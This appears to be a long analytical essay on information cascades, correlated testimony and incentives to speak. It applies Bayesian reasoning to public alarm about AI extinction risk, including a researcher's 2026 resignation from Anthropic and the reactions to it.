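A unanimous run of any length gives an outside observer as much evidence as two impressions. Its likelihood ratio is (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4, whether it includes three people or three million. That would move a reader from 10% to 38%. Condorcet's formula, which assumes independent votes, would give a ratio of almost 4,800 for ten matching verdicts.

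The outcome also depends on who happens to speak first. If the first two people have alarming impressions and the next two have reassuring ones, everyone ends up alarmed, but reversing the order leaves everyone reassured.

Two changes to the assumptions make the run even weaker evidence. In the 1992 version, people flip a coin when the evidence balances, so Bob may have agreed with Ann by chance. The cascade is then right only about 75% of the time, and the ratio falls to about 3. The second change, from the review, is that forming an impression takes a little effort. Bob then has no reason to make that effort, because even a contrary impression would only balance Ann's verdict. Neither does anyone after him, so the whole run provides only as much evidence as Ann's single impression, a ratio of 2.3. This case may be more realistic for a subject like extinction risk, where forming an independent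 view could take months.

### What breaks a cascade

People who understand how a cascade began know that it rests on about two impressions, even if a million people have joined it. Suppose everyone is announcing that a danger is serious, and then a public report that is only as reliable as one person's impression points the other way. The next person whose own impression is reassuring now has two pieces of evidence on each side, and disagrees with the others. People's verdicts then reflect their own impressions again, at least until one side regains a lead of two. In the coin-flip version, a report that was right just 57% of the time would be enough to break the cascade.

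Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how occasional public reports affect cascades when each person's impression is right 75% of the time. With no reports, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade 81% of the time. One report per thousand people, on average, raises this to 86%, and ten raise it to 98%. They describe a possible real case in a New Mexico village, where the share of maize growers planting a new hybrid rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% within two years. The hybrid yielded three times as much, but the villagers had decided it tasted worse.

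A well-informed dissenter can have the same effect. Someone whose judgment is right 90% of the time has evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9, which outweighs the cascade's 5.4, so they will contradict the crowd if their evidence points the other way. Anyone who knows their accuracy should then think the crowd is probably wrong, at odds of about 5:3. If they agree with the crowd instead, the combined ratio rises to 49. Either way, a late verdict from someone able to resist the crowd can be stronger evidence than all the earlier verdicts together. Even when nobody knows how accurate the dissenter is, dissent suggests strong evidence, though in real life it may also suggest stubbornness.

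People can also keep a cascade from forming by passing on their reasons. If Carol said that her own impression was reassuring but that she was deferring to Ann and Bob, Dan would learn something from her. However, Bikhchandani and colleagues point out in their review that people seldom pass on all their reasons, especially those they got from others, and that wrong cascades can still form and persist when people pass on only some of them.

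Stating a probability works almost as well as giving reasons. After two alarmed verdicts, Carol would say "serious" whatever her impression, but her credence would be 93% if her impression was alarming and 70% if it was reassuring. An expert who gives a percentage therefore tells us more than one who signs a statement. The benefit shrinks if people round their estimates to a popular figure such as 10%, because this hides small differences in what they know. The benefit also depends on people having a reason to be roughly right. In Banerjee's model, people can choose any point on a line but are rewarded only for finding the exact spot, so they may all copy an early guess.

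Another weakness of signed statements is that they don't list the people who declined to sign. The review describes a model by Guarino, Harmgart and Huck in which people can see how many others have adopted something, but not how many turned it down or how many have already decided. Only a cascade of adoption can start in these conditions, and in a large population one almost certainly will, whether or not adoption is the right choice. People would need a count of refusals to tell whether it is.

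### When people consult the same AI system

In the standard model, everyone starts with independent knowledge, which copying then hides. If many people ask the same AI system, part of that knowledge was never independent. *AI in Information Cascades* (Wang, 2026) assumes that each person who arrives has some chance of being an AI user. All AI users see the same answer, while the others each have their own impression, and nobody can see who used the AI.

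When many people repeat the same AI answer, long runs of agreement become more common. But people who know that a run may be one AI answer repeated will discount it and rely more on their own impressions, which can delay a cascade and reveal more of what each person privately knows.

If the AI system is less reliable than a person's own impression, its answer never becomes public, and wrong cascades are more likely than in the standard model once over half of people use it. (If people settle ties by their own impression, as Bob did, any amount of AI use makes wrong cascades more likely.) If the AI system is more reliable than two people who agree (right more than 84.5% of the time in our example), everyone ends up following it, so the group is wrong exactly as often as the AI system is. Between these levels, improving the AI system can make the group wrong more often. When impressions are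 right 70% of the time and one person in ten uses AI, Wang finds two points at which a slight improvement in the AI system raises the chance of a wrong cascade, by about three percentage points at one and four at the other.

*One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked at a case where everyone can see the same AI prediction, such as a label predicting whether a news story is true. If the label is at least as reliable as a reader's own impression, a rational first reader will repeat it, and so will all the others. A thousand comments that agree with the label then add no evidence to it. The paper fitted its model to an earlier experiment in which people judged news stories with help from an AI system that was better at the task than they were. The average participant gave the AI prediction less weight than their own impression, but as much weight as the judgments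 of three to six other people. Most participants would not have followed the AI prediction on its own, though a minority relied on it enough to start a cascade at once.

These results could matter for beliefs about extinction risk, because language models give very similar answers about it. If people increasingly form their views by asking a chatbot, growing public agreement could mostly come from people repeating the chatbots' answer without mentioning where they got it.

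### Cascades in the laboratory

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the standard model in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). An experimenter picked one of two urns at random. One held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and the other held the reverse, so a single draw pointed to the correct urn two-thirds of the time. Six participants took turns drawing a ball in private, putting it back and announcing which urn they thought had been picked. They were paid cash for a correct answer. Cascades formed in about seven in ten of the rounds where the early announcements made one possible, and in some of these cascades participants settled on the wrong urn.

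So people do sometimes follow others against their own evidence, but they may not do it often enough. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled data from 13 experiments of this type to estimate how often a participant's own signal was wrong in each situation, and therefore when following the others would have earned them more. In those cases, most participants stuck with their own signal. The average participant gave it up only if the odds that it was wrong were above 2:1, although anything above 1:1 should have been enough. In an earlier version of the paper, Weizsäcker reported that participants earned 53% of the possible payoffs in these situations, hardly more than they would have earned by choosing at random.

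In *The Wisdom Of Others*, the economist Hanson notes that the dataset contains 29,923 decisions by 2,813 participants. He also suggests that a wish to look confident could reinforce this stubbornness outside the laboratory, because copying others shows a lack of confidence in your own information and analysis.

The stubbornness is probably milder than Weizsäcker found. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment on *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, pointed out that the analysis had estimated the reliability of the signals from the data, even though the experimenters had told participants the true figures. With the true figures and a slightly different set of experiments, participants followed others 60% of the time when they should have, compared with 44% in the original analysis. They earned 87% of what they could have, and the odds at which the average participant followed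 others fell to about 1.6:1.

If people are a bit too slow to follow others, Bob's and Carol's successors would keep revealing their own impressions for longer, and a belief that became popular among them would have more independent evidence behind it than the cascade model implies. In the review's example, the first ten people greatly overrate their own impressions and act on them, so everyone who comes later has ten impressions to learn from. But this benefit depends on the later people knowing which verdicts were independent.

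### Counting the same source twice

Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann tested whether people can correct for a shared source in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019). Correlation neglect means treating opinions that share a source as if they were independent. Participants estimated an unknown number from computer-generated reports. One report gave the first computer's estimate, and each of three others gave the average of that estimate and another computer's. Participants knew how the reports were calculated.

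Suppose the first computer's estimate is 400 and the other three computers' estimates are 200. The reports will be 400, 300, 300 and 300. The reports average 325, but the original estimates average 250. Averaging the reports gives the first estimate five-eighths of the weight, when it should get a quarter.

Many participants made roughly this mistake, while others corrected for the overlap almost completely. Most participants could do the arithmetic, and their answers improved a lot when the experimenters drew their attention to the original estimates. Their main difficulty was noticing the problem. This is harder with news coverage, because journalists rarely say how much they took from one another's articles.

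*The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) describes four experiments in which participants read several reports that agreed on a claim. In some cases the reports drew on independent primary sources, and in others they all drew on the same one. Participants were equally confident in the claim either way, even if they had just said that a consensus of independent sources was more believable.

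Saoirse Connor Desai, Belinda Xie and Brett Hayes qualified this result in *Getting to the source of the illusion of consensus* (2022). They suspected that the participants had not been sure the primary sources were independent. They found the same illusion when the sources' independence was unclear, but when they made it plain, participants gave more weight to the claim with several sources behind it. So people can distinguish repeated from independent evidence, but they may need more help than a normal news story provides.

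Coady's argument about followers implies that participants also had some reason to give the repeated source extra credit, but hardly as much as several independent studies would deserve.

### How people can be both too stubborn and too trusting

These findings seem to conflict, since people who insist on their own evidence should be hard to sway by repetition. *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory* (March and Ziegelmeyer, 2018) reports both errors in one experiment. Participants saw a growing series of public guesses by people whose private signals were right 67% of the time. They then made their own guesses using private signals that were right 57%, 67% or 86% of the time in different parts of the session.

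Because the public guessers could copy one another, a run of their guesses gave at most as much evidence as two of their signals, a likelihood ratio of 4. A signal that is right 86% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 6, so participants who held one should have ignored the public guesses. But when guesses against their signal outnumbered guesses for it by four or more, the average participant followed the majority. Participants with these strong signals would have earned more if they had never seen anyone else's guess.

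When signals were weakest, participants stuck to their own signals too often. If a single public guess contradicted their signal, they followed the guess only slightly more often than the signal, even though the incentive to follow the guess was 1.75 times as strong.

A reader could easily make both errors at once by giving each verdict too little weight but treating them all as independent. In the cascade above, impressions are right 70% of the time and the reader starts at 10%. The first verdict should count for a ratio of 2.3, and the second should bring the total to 5.4, where it should stay. A reader who gives every verdict a ratio of only 1.5 but never stops multiplying will have too low a total through the fourth verdict and too high a total from the fifth, when it reaches 7.6.

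| Unanimous verdicts heard | Correct credence | This reader's credence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.6% | 14.3% |
| 2 | 37.7% | 20.0% |
| 4 | 37.7% | 36.0% |
| 10 | 37.7% | 86.5% |
| 20 | 37.7% | 99.7% |

Such a reader would appear to update too little in an experiment with short runs and too much in one with long runs. As a risk belief spreads, they would react too little to the first few qualified people who voiced it and far too much to the hundreds who later repeated it.

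This simplifies what the participants did. In a follow-up experiment, March and Ziegelmeyer showed participants other people's signals directly, so there was no copying to overlook. The average participant still gave up a strong signal of their own when the evidence favoured it by 1.4 to 1. Part of the excess trust therefore comes from adding up evidence badly. The stubbornness with weak signals arose mainly because participants wrongly thought the public guessers paid little attention to their own signals.

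Overcounting also makes a cascade less fragile. Carol's successors are easy to sway because they know they are copying. In a model by the economist Aislinn Bohren, summarised in a review by Bikhchandani and colleagues, people may badly underestimate how much others copy. If they do, they treat each new follower as fresh evidence and grow more confident as the crowd grows, until they are nearly certain of an answer that may be wrong. A small piece of contrary news would no longer move them. A belief's survival for years therefore doesn't prove that it began with good evidence.

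### Availability cascades

Repetition can also make a danger seem more likely to people who aren't counting opinions. Psychologists have found that people judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, a habit that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the availability heuristic. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that this can become self-reinforcing. Coverage of a danger makes it easier to recall, so it seems more probable. People then talk about it more and journalists cover it more, which makes it even easier to recall. Kuran and Sunstein add that some people join in to protect their reputations, and that activists and companies with something to gain can start the process deliberately.

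One of their cases is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, where a chemical company had buried thousands of tons of waste in the 1940s and early 1950s. In 1978, after stories in the local newspaper and a campaign by residents, the state declared a health emergency and moved out more than 200 families. In May 1980, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that a study had found chromosome damage in some of the remaining residents. The study had no control group, so nobody could tell whether the damage was unusual. Within days President Carter declared a second emergency, which allowed hundreds more families to leave, and later that year Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up toxic waste across the country.

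Kuran and Sunstein argue that the evidence of harm at Love Canal never justified this level of alarm, and that people were persuaded in large part by constant repetition. Their case is less clear than it looked in 1999, because a state follow-up study published in 2008 found a raised rate of birth defects among children born there. But a reader in another state who saw fifty news stories in 1980 had far fewer than fifty pieces of evidence, because the stories were about one site and a few studies. The number of stories mostly reflected interest in the subject.

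In the standard cascade model, the public belief stops moving after two matching verdicts in a row, but in an availability cascade it keeps rising each time the claim is repeated, even if no one has learned anything. An availability cascade can still correct a mistake. If people had been ignoring a real danger, more coverage may bring their fears closer to the truth and prompt someone to fund better studies, which would be evidence regardless of what led to them.

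### Signs that a spreading belief is a cascade

Unanimity is itself a reason to suspect copying. If ten independent people are each right 70% of the time, they will all give the right answer less than 3% of the time. If they copy as Carol did, all ten will give the right answer 49% of the time. Suppose you hear ten unanimous verdicts and had thought beforehand that there was only a 10% chance that these people were copying. The likelihood ratio is then:

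(0.1 × 0.49 + 0.9 × 0.7¹⁰) / (0.1 × 0.09 + 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰) ≈ 8.3

A small suspicion of copying reduces the ratio from almost 4,800 to about 8. Even a 1% suspicion reduces it to about 36. Before giving a large unanimous group much more weight than a cascade, a reader therefore needs strong evidence that its members made up their minds separately.

The speed at which a belief spreads is a less useful sign of a cascade, because beliefs also spread quickly when everyone has seen the same decisive evidence, as after a major accident. Copying is more likely if the only news was that more people had come to hold the belief.

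The clearest sign of a cascade is that people have set aside their own evidence. An engineer might say that nothing in their own work seems dangerous, but that so many experts are worried that they must have a reason. A survey could detect this by asking respondents what their own work suggests about the risk and, separately, what they believe overall. If most said that their work was reassuring but that they were alarmed overall, their alarm would be coming from something other than their own work. It could still be justified, since the engineer may be right to defer to people who have studied the question more closely.

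Another useful comparison is between groups that have the same evidence but talk to different people. Bikhchandani and colleagues looked for behaviour that was local and had little to do with the merits of the options, because early accidents will send separate groups in different directions. American conservatives could read the same research as liberals, yet only the liberals grew more worried about AI ending humanity. This suggests that social influence affected one group or both, although the groups may also trust different experts.

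How strongly people react to small news is another clue to whether a belief spread through a cascade. If one reassuring paper caused half of a belief's supporters to abandon it, they probably had little evidence of their own. But a belief that stays stable after such news might still have begun as a cascade among people who mistook copied opinions for independent agreement.

Finally, the reader can check whether people answered separately and in what form. An anonymous survey that asks for percentages leaves much less room for copying than a series of public declarations. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 disagreed far more about extinction risk than they would have if they were simply copying a figure from one another. But they could still have copied the idea that the risk is worth taking seriously, since a researcher who answers 2% and one who answers 40% may both have got that idea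 from the same few colleagues.

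## Who speaks, who stays silent and what they gain or lose

People have little reason to exaggerate or hide their fears in an anonymous survey. But most of what the public hears about AI risk comes from people who speak under their own names while employers, investors and colleagues listen. When one of them calls AI dangerous, a reader has to judge whether the speaker believes it and, if so, how strong that belief is as evidence of danger.

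### Sincerity and accuracy

Suppose that 50% of the AI researchers who believe the danger is serious would say so in an interview, and that 20% of those who don't believe it would say the same, perhaps because alarm makes their work sound important. The statement then has a likelihood ratio of 50/20, or 2.5, in favor of the speaker believing it. If you thought there was a 50% chance that a researcher believed in the danger, hearing the statement should raise your estimate to 71%.

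Now suppose that speaking up would cost the researcher a lot of money, so only 30% of believers and 3% of non-believers would do it. The ratio is now 10, and your credence that the speaker is sincere rises to 91%. The costly statement is better evidence because the cost deters non-believers more than believers. If the cost had halved the share of each group that speaks up, the ratio would have stayed at 2.5.

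Silence tells you less when speaking is expensive. In this example, 70% of believers and 97% of non-believers stay silent, a ratio of 0.72.

These ratios are for sincerity, and the ratio for H, the serious-risk hypothesis, is always closer to 1. Let r be the ratio for sincerity, a the probability that a researcher believes in the danger if H is true, and b the same probability if H is false. If the truth affects what researchers say only through what they believe, then:

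likelihood ratio for H = [ra + (1 − a)] / [rb + (1 − b)]

The table takes a as 60% and b as 30%, for a reader who starts with a 10% credence in H.

| What the reader observes | Ratio for sincerity | Ratio for H | Credence in H afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence, when speaking is costly | 0.72 | 0.91 | 9.2% |
| A cheap statement | 2.5 | 1.31 | 12.7% |
| A costly statement | 10 | 1.73 | 16.1% |
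| Proof that the researcher believes it | no limit | 2 | 18.2% |

Even perfect proof of sincerity can't raise the ratio for H above a/b, which is 2 here. Incentives mainly affect r. They can also affect a and b, since people sometimes come to believe what it is in their interest to believe, but such people would still pass any test of sincerity.

### How silence can end suddenly

Preference falsification means hiding what one believes or wants because of social pressure. Kuran (1989) used it in *Sparks and prairie fires* to explain why revolutions surprise even their leaders. In the model, people choose which side to support in public by weighing their reputation against the discomfort of misrepresenting themselves. Supporting a side is better for a person's reputation when many others support it too, so a government that most people privately hate can look secure. In September 1977, 16 months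 before Iran's monarchy fell, a CIA study found the shah's position very secure. In spring 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, was still telling close associates that the shah would put down the unrest.

Kuran's model is about political preferences, but employees who think their company's product could kill everyone face a similar choice. They may keep quiet until enough colleagues have spoken. Employees who think extinction very unlikely might keep quiet too. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, describes staff at the leading AI companies, and especially at Anthropic, as working with "a religious energy", which could make such doubts hard to voice.

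The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) that a small change in one person can greatly alter how many people act in such situations. In his example, 100 people are in a square where a riot might start. Each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins in.

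In general, if F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) is the share acting at time t, then:

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

The process stops when the share of people acting equals the share whose thresholds have been met. Granovetter concluded that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". A newspaper would describe a crowd of radicals in one square and a lone troublemaker in the other, although the two crowds differed in only one of their 100 members.

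Suppose instead that these are 100 researchers who all privately fear a catastrophe, and that the thresholds are for saying so in public. With nobody at a threshold of 1, only one of them speaks. If the company then hires someone with that threshold, all of them will soon be speaking, and an outsider might think that alarm had spread through the company, even though nobody has changed their mind.

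Real people don't follow exact thresholds. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) lets people occasionally act before their threshold is reached or fail to act after it. A little of this randomness carried the group across small gaps between thresholds and removed most of the fragility. Whether a wave occurred then depended more on how strongly the group as a whole wanted to act. A wave of warnings is therefore probably better evidence of widespread private concern than Granovetter's example implies, but that concern could be years old.

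The first person to speak takes the biggest risk. Once a hundred colleagues have spoken, speaking carries little risk, and the likelihood ratio for sincerity might fall from 10 to 2.5. It could fall further if staying silent has started to look bad.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which an AI model learns from a huge body of text. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Nolan reported that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had, but were locked in a race to reach superintelligence first. Coxon added that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could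 kill us all", that this was not a marketing stunt, and that executives who sounded measured in the press expressed fear in private.

In Axios' *Scoop*, Coxon said he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity in the company would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still owned equity in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but feared the pressure to race would make it cut corners.

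About 90 minutes after the thread appeared, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. In the same post, he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. A third Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

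Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected warnings from nine people, including Coxon. Anna Wang of Anthropic said the fear was common among her peers. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was more guarded, saying he didn't know what probability to put on literal extinction but thought that at the current "frankly terrifying" pace, humanity would be lucky to avoid all the bad outcomes. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

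*‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, but that figure seems to count views, and one person can view a post several times. Forlini (2026) put the count above 150 million on 10 September, and paddo put it at 169 million three days later. By comparison, Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Leike had also accused his employer of neglecting safety.

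Politicians reacted within two days. Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. President Trump largely dismissed the concerns as fearmongering (Hallas, *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*, 2026). By early October, Coxon was due to testify at a New York City Council hearing (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026).

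Nobody has shown why this resignation spread when others hadn't, but there are several plausible reasons. Lichtenberg points out that the American public had turned against data centres earlier that year, and that 64% of respondents in a recent Reuters/Ipsos poll opposed building them rapidly. Lambert compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, and says the summer's hacking incidents and AI's breakthroughs in mathematics had since dried the ground. Coxon had also arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before posting. The thread had 28 times as many views as Leike's, but that doesn't make it even twice as credible.

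The industry's researchers had already spoken up before that week. In July, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Signing alongside a thousand colleagues was presumably much safer than resigning, and the letter's request was milder than Coxon's accusations. The change in September was largely that far more people were listening.

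### Marketing, novelty and framing

Many people suspected that the warnings were marketing, since a product that might end the world sounds powerful. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and Nolan reported that Anthropic's valuation could approach $2 trillion. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, had already argued in *The Psychology of AI Doom* (The Batch, 2025) that a few entrepreneurs were using the supposed dangers of their technology to attract investors, and that companies training large models had pushed for rules that would burden their competitors. The linguist Emily Bender had complained of "glorified press releases about existential risks" in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (2023).

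This explanation fits a chief executive's warnings better than Coxon's. Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity, accused the company of acting irresponsibly and urged researchers at other labs to call for different conditions. But the size of his sacrifice is hard to judge. He may not have earned much in four months, and he kept his stake in OpenAI. He also became famous, although he could hardly have counted on that.

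The other speakers gave up less. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would burn his equity "to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival, but he gave up none of it by writing this. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence was awkward, since finding one is part of his job, but less awkward than it would have been elsewhere, because Anthropic has long presented itself as the company that takes the danger most seriously. A ratio for sincerity of 10 seems reasonable for Coxon, and one closer to 2.5 for most of those who replied.

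The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, raises different objections, one of which is that the claims were not new. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had published a book about the danger in 2014, Stephen Hawking had warned of it repeatedly, and governments had held summits on it. Ball found it odd that a junior researcher's resignation had set off a panic. Anyone who knew about those warnings has good reason to react less, since Coxon's thread contained little new information about AI systems. When Axios asked Coxon about the danger, he mentioned the recent hacks and models that can tell when they are being tested, and the public could already read about both.

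Ball also argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate. In Ball's view, technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations are beyond ordinary understanding, and journalists have assumed that the people who make AI must know best. Ball suspects that these people have come to believe the myth themselves. If so, they are sincere, and giving up equity to prove it would not answer the objection. In the formula, this view puts a and b close together, because the industry would have produced this fear whether or not the danger was real. If a is 60% and b is 50%, proof that researchers are sincere favors H by a ratio of only 1.2, and a reader who starts at 10% ends below 12%.

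Lambert, who is closer to the industry, reaches a similar position. He thinks that Coxon acted in good faith and that a substantial group of lab employees share Coxon's views, but he considers the chance of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing. He argues that life inside these companies distorts people's judgment, and that self-improving AI systems will run into bottlenecks that insiders underestimate.

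One reply to Ball and Lambert is that lab employees work with models the public has not seen, so their beliefs may reflect evidence that outsiders lack. Another is that many of them have repeatedly been right about how fast AI would advance, as Lambert grants. That record is a stronger reason to trust their forecasts of what AI will be able to do than to trust their forecasts of extinction, which also depend on how such systems would behave and how governments and companies would respond.

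### What the episode should change

Two hypothetical readers would both put H at 10% if they knew nothing about what researchers at the AI companies believe. Both think there is a 60% chance that these researchers would be seriously worried if H were true, and a 30% chance if it were false. Both treat the researchers' worry as a single opinion because the researchers share so much evidence and talk to each other so often.

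One reader has always suspected that the warnings were marketing, giving them no weight and putting the chance that the researchers are really worried at 33%. The other reader took the researchers at their word years ago and so has already raised their risk estimate from 10% to 18%. Suppose the September episode as a whole is 10 times as likely if the researchers are sincere as if they are not.

| | Doubted their sincerity | Already believed them |
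|---|---|---|
| Credence that researchers are worried, before | 33% | about 100% |
| Credence that researchers are worried, after | 83% | about 100% |
| Credence in H, before | 10% | 18% |
| Credence in H, after | 16% | 18% |
| Chance of catastrophe, before | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Chance of catastrophe, after | 3.6% | 4.0% |

The doubter changes their mind a lot about the researchers and a little about AI. The other reader has no reason to change their estimate, however shocking the week felt, because it already included the researchers' worry. If they raised it on hearing Hubinger's figure, they would count the same opinion twice. A reader who suspected that the researchers were exaggerating slightly would change their mind somewhat, but less than the doubter.

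### People who change their minds

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about AI's risks. As Lichtenberg recalls, Hinton said he no longer believed that general AI was decades away, and he put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%. That July, Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, told a US Senate subcommittee that human-level AI, once thought to be decades or even centuries away, might arrive within a few years or decades. Both had spent their careers developing the methods behind the AI systems that now worried them.

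A convert like this can be better evidence than someone who has been worried all along. A person who has warned about AI for twenty years will almost certainly do so again this year. If the probability of that warning is 98% when H is true and 95% when H is false, its likelihood ratio is only 1.03. The person's original judgment may have been excellent, but a reader who has followed the subject has already counted it. A sceptic's change of mind is harder to predict. Suppose a sceptic who looks at the latest evidence has a 20% chance of changing sides if H is true and a 5% chance if H is false. The conversion then has a likelihood ratio of 4.

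By the same figures, a sceptic who looks at the evidence and stays sceptical has a ratio of 80/95, or 0.84. If ten sceptics look independently and one converts, the combined ratio is 4 × 0.84⁹, or about 0.85, which is slight evidence against H. If two convert, it is about 4. You can't tell how strongly a famous conversion supports H until you know how many similar people did not convert. LeCun, for example, saw the same progress as Hinton and Bengio and remained a prominent sceptic of extinction risk.

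People who stop worrying are evidence too. If believers abandon the belief with a probability of 5% when H is true and 20% when H is false, one person who abandons it cancels one convert. These people are harder to find, because a researcher who gradually becomes less afraid has no reason to resign or call a newspaper. A list of people who changed their minds, compiled from the news, will therefore overrepresent those who became worried, even if equal numbers are moving each way.

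Hinton and Bengio also do not count as two separate converts with a combined ratio of 16, because they were old colleagues reacting to the same advance in language models. A reader who had already become more worried because of those models had counted part of their evidence. Hinton and Bengio had also changed their minds largely about how soon powerful AI would arrive, which affects the risk but is a different question from whether such AI would be dangerous.

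### Who enters a field and who comes to a talk

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a public event at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for 13 minutes and then discussed the argument with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised objections. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the survey answers that 89 people gave before and after the event.

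Before the talk, respondents to the Harvard survey already put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 50.5% on average, and 57% of them put it at 40% or more. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave an average of 16.2% on a similar question. The wording explains some of the gap, since the Harvard survey asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The main reason is probably self-selection, because people who are already worried are more likely to go to a talk with that title. If 12% of local people put the risk at 40% or more, and they were ten times as likely as others to attend, they would make up 58% of the audience.

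After the event, the average rose to 56.9%, with 29 people moving up and six moving down. Among the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine moved up and none moved down. Among the ten who described themselves as experts, none moved up and two moved down, which is too few to conclude much from. Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734:1 for the overall rise, comparing the hypothesis that upward shifts were more common with the hypothesis that both directions were equally likely. This is strong evidence that the event changed people's answers but hardly any evidence about AI, because an able speaker would probably have persuaded newcomers whether or not the argument was sound.

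Selection also affects academic fields. In a 2009 survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 72% of specialists in the philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards belief in God, compared with about 15% of philosophers overall. Religious people are more likely to choose the subject, which may explain the gap. But the specialists also know the arguments best, so the gap could also be evidence that the arguments are good. To separate these explanations, we would need to know what the specialists believed before they began, and how many moved towards or away from belief as they studied.

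AI safety has the same problem. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible is unlikely to spend a career trying to prevent it, so it is unsurprising that the head of alignment science at Anthropic is worried. Marks also remarked that senior staff are the most concerned, which may have the same explanation. Senior people know more, but many of them probably joined early, and Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI to start a company that put more emphasis on safety. Coxon's worry is a little more informative in this respect, because he worked on making models more capable.

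Selection can also bias risk estimates downwards. Kestin and Soares note that AI researchers could lean towards low estimates because people who think a technology might kill everyone have a reason not to build it. Researchers who become frightened later may leave, as Coxon and Leike did. A poll of the remaining staff would miss them, so it could show concern falling at a company even if nobody there had become less worried.

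## Beliefs that began on the fringe and spread that was expected

A few years before 2023, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and a colleague made a simple model of how AI might develop. It included a "wake-up", the point at which the world would realise what was happening and start to take it seriously. For anyone who already expected a wake-up, the alarm of September 2026 was only partly new information.

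### Why an expected event changes little

Suppose a reader gives H, the serious-risk hypothesis, a credence of 10%. They think concern about AI has a 90% chance of becoming mainstream if H is true and a 70% chance if it is false. Overall, they expect it with a probability of 72%. If concern does become mainstream, their credence in H should rise to 12.5%. If it doesn't, their credence should fall to 3.6%. The average of these two figures, weighted by how probable each outcome is, is the credence they started with:

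0.72 × 12.5% + 0.28 × 3.6% = 10%

This always holds. For any claim H and any possible observation E:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not-E) × P(H | not-E)

The right-hand side divides the cases where H is true into those where E happens and those where it doesn't. It follows, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky explains in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, that if you expect to be more confident on average after looking at some evidence, you already have reason to be more confident now.

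*A Brief Test of Your Bayesian Intuition* asks what you should expect to believe about an unknown probability after two more observations. Most of the Bayesian statisticians who tried the question wrongly thought their expected belief would be more precise than their present one. Averaged over everything they might observe, it is exactly the same.

The equation also limits how much an expected event can raise anyone's belief. Since the second term can't be negative, P(H | E) can't be greater than P(H) / P(E). Our reader, who gave the spread of concern a probability of 72%, can't go above 13.9%, however they interpret it. Someone who also started at 10% but gave the spread a probability of only 20% could go as high as 50%. Because the limit depends on the earlier forecast, and people easily misremember how surprising something was, it helps to have written the forecast down beforehand.

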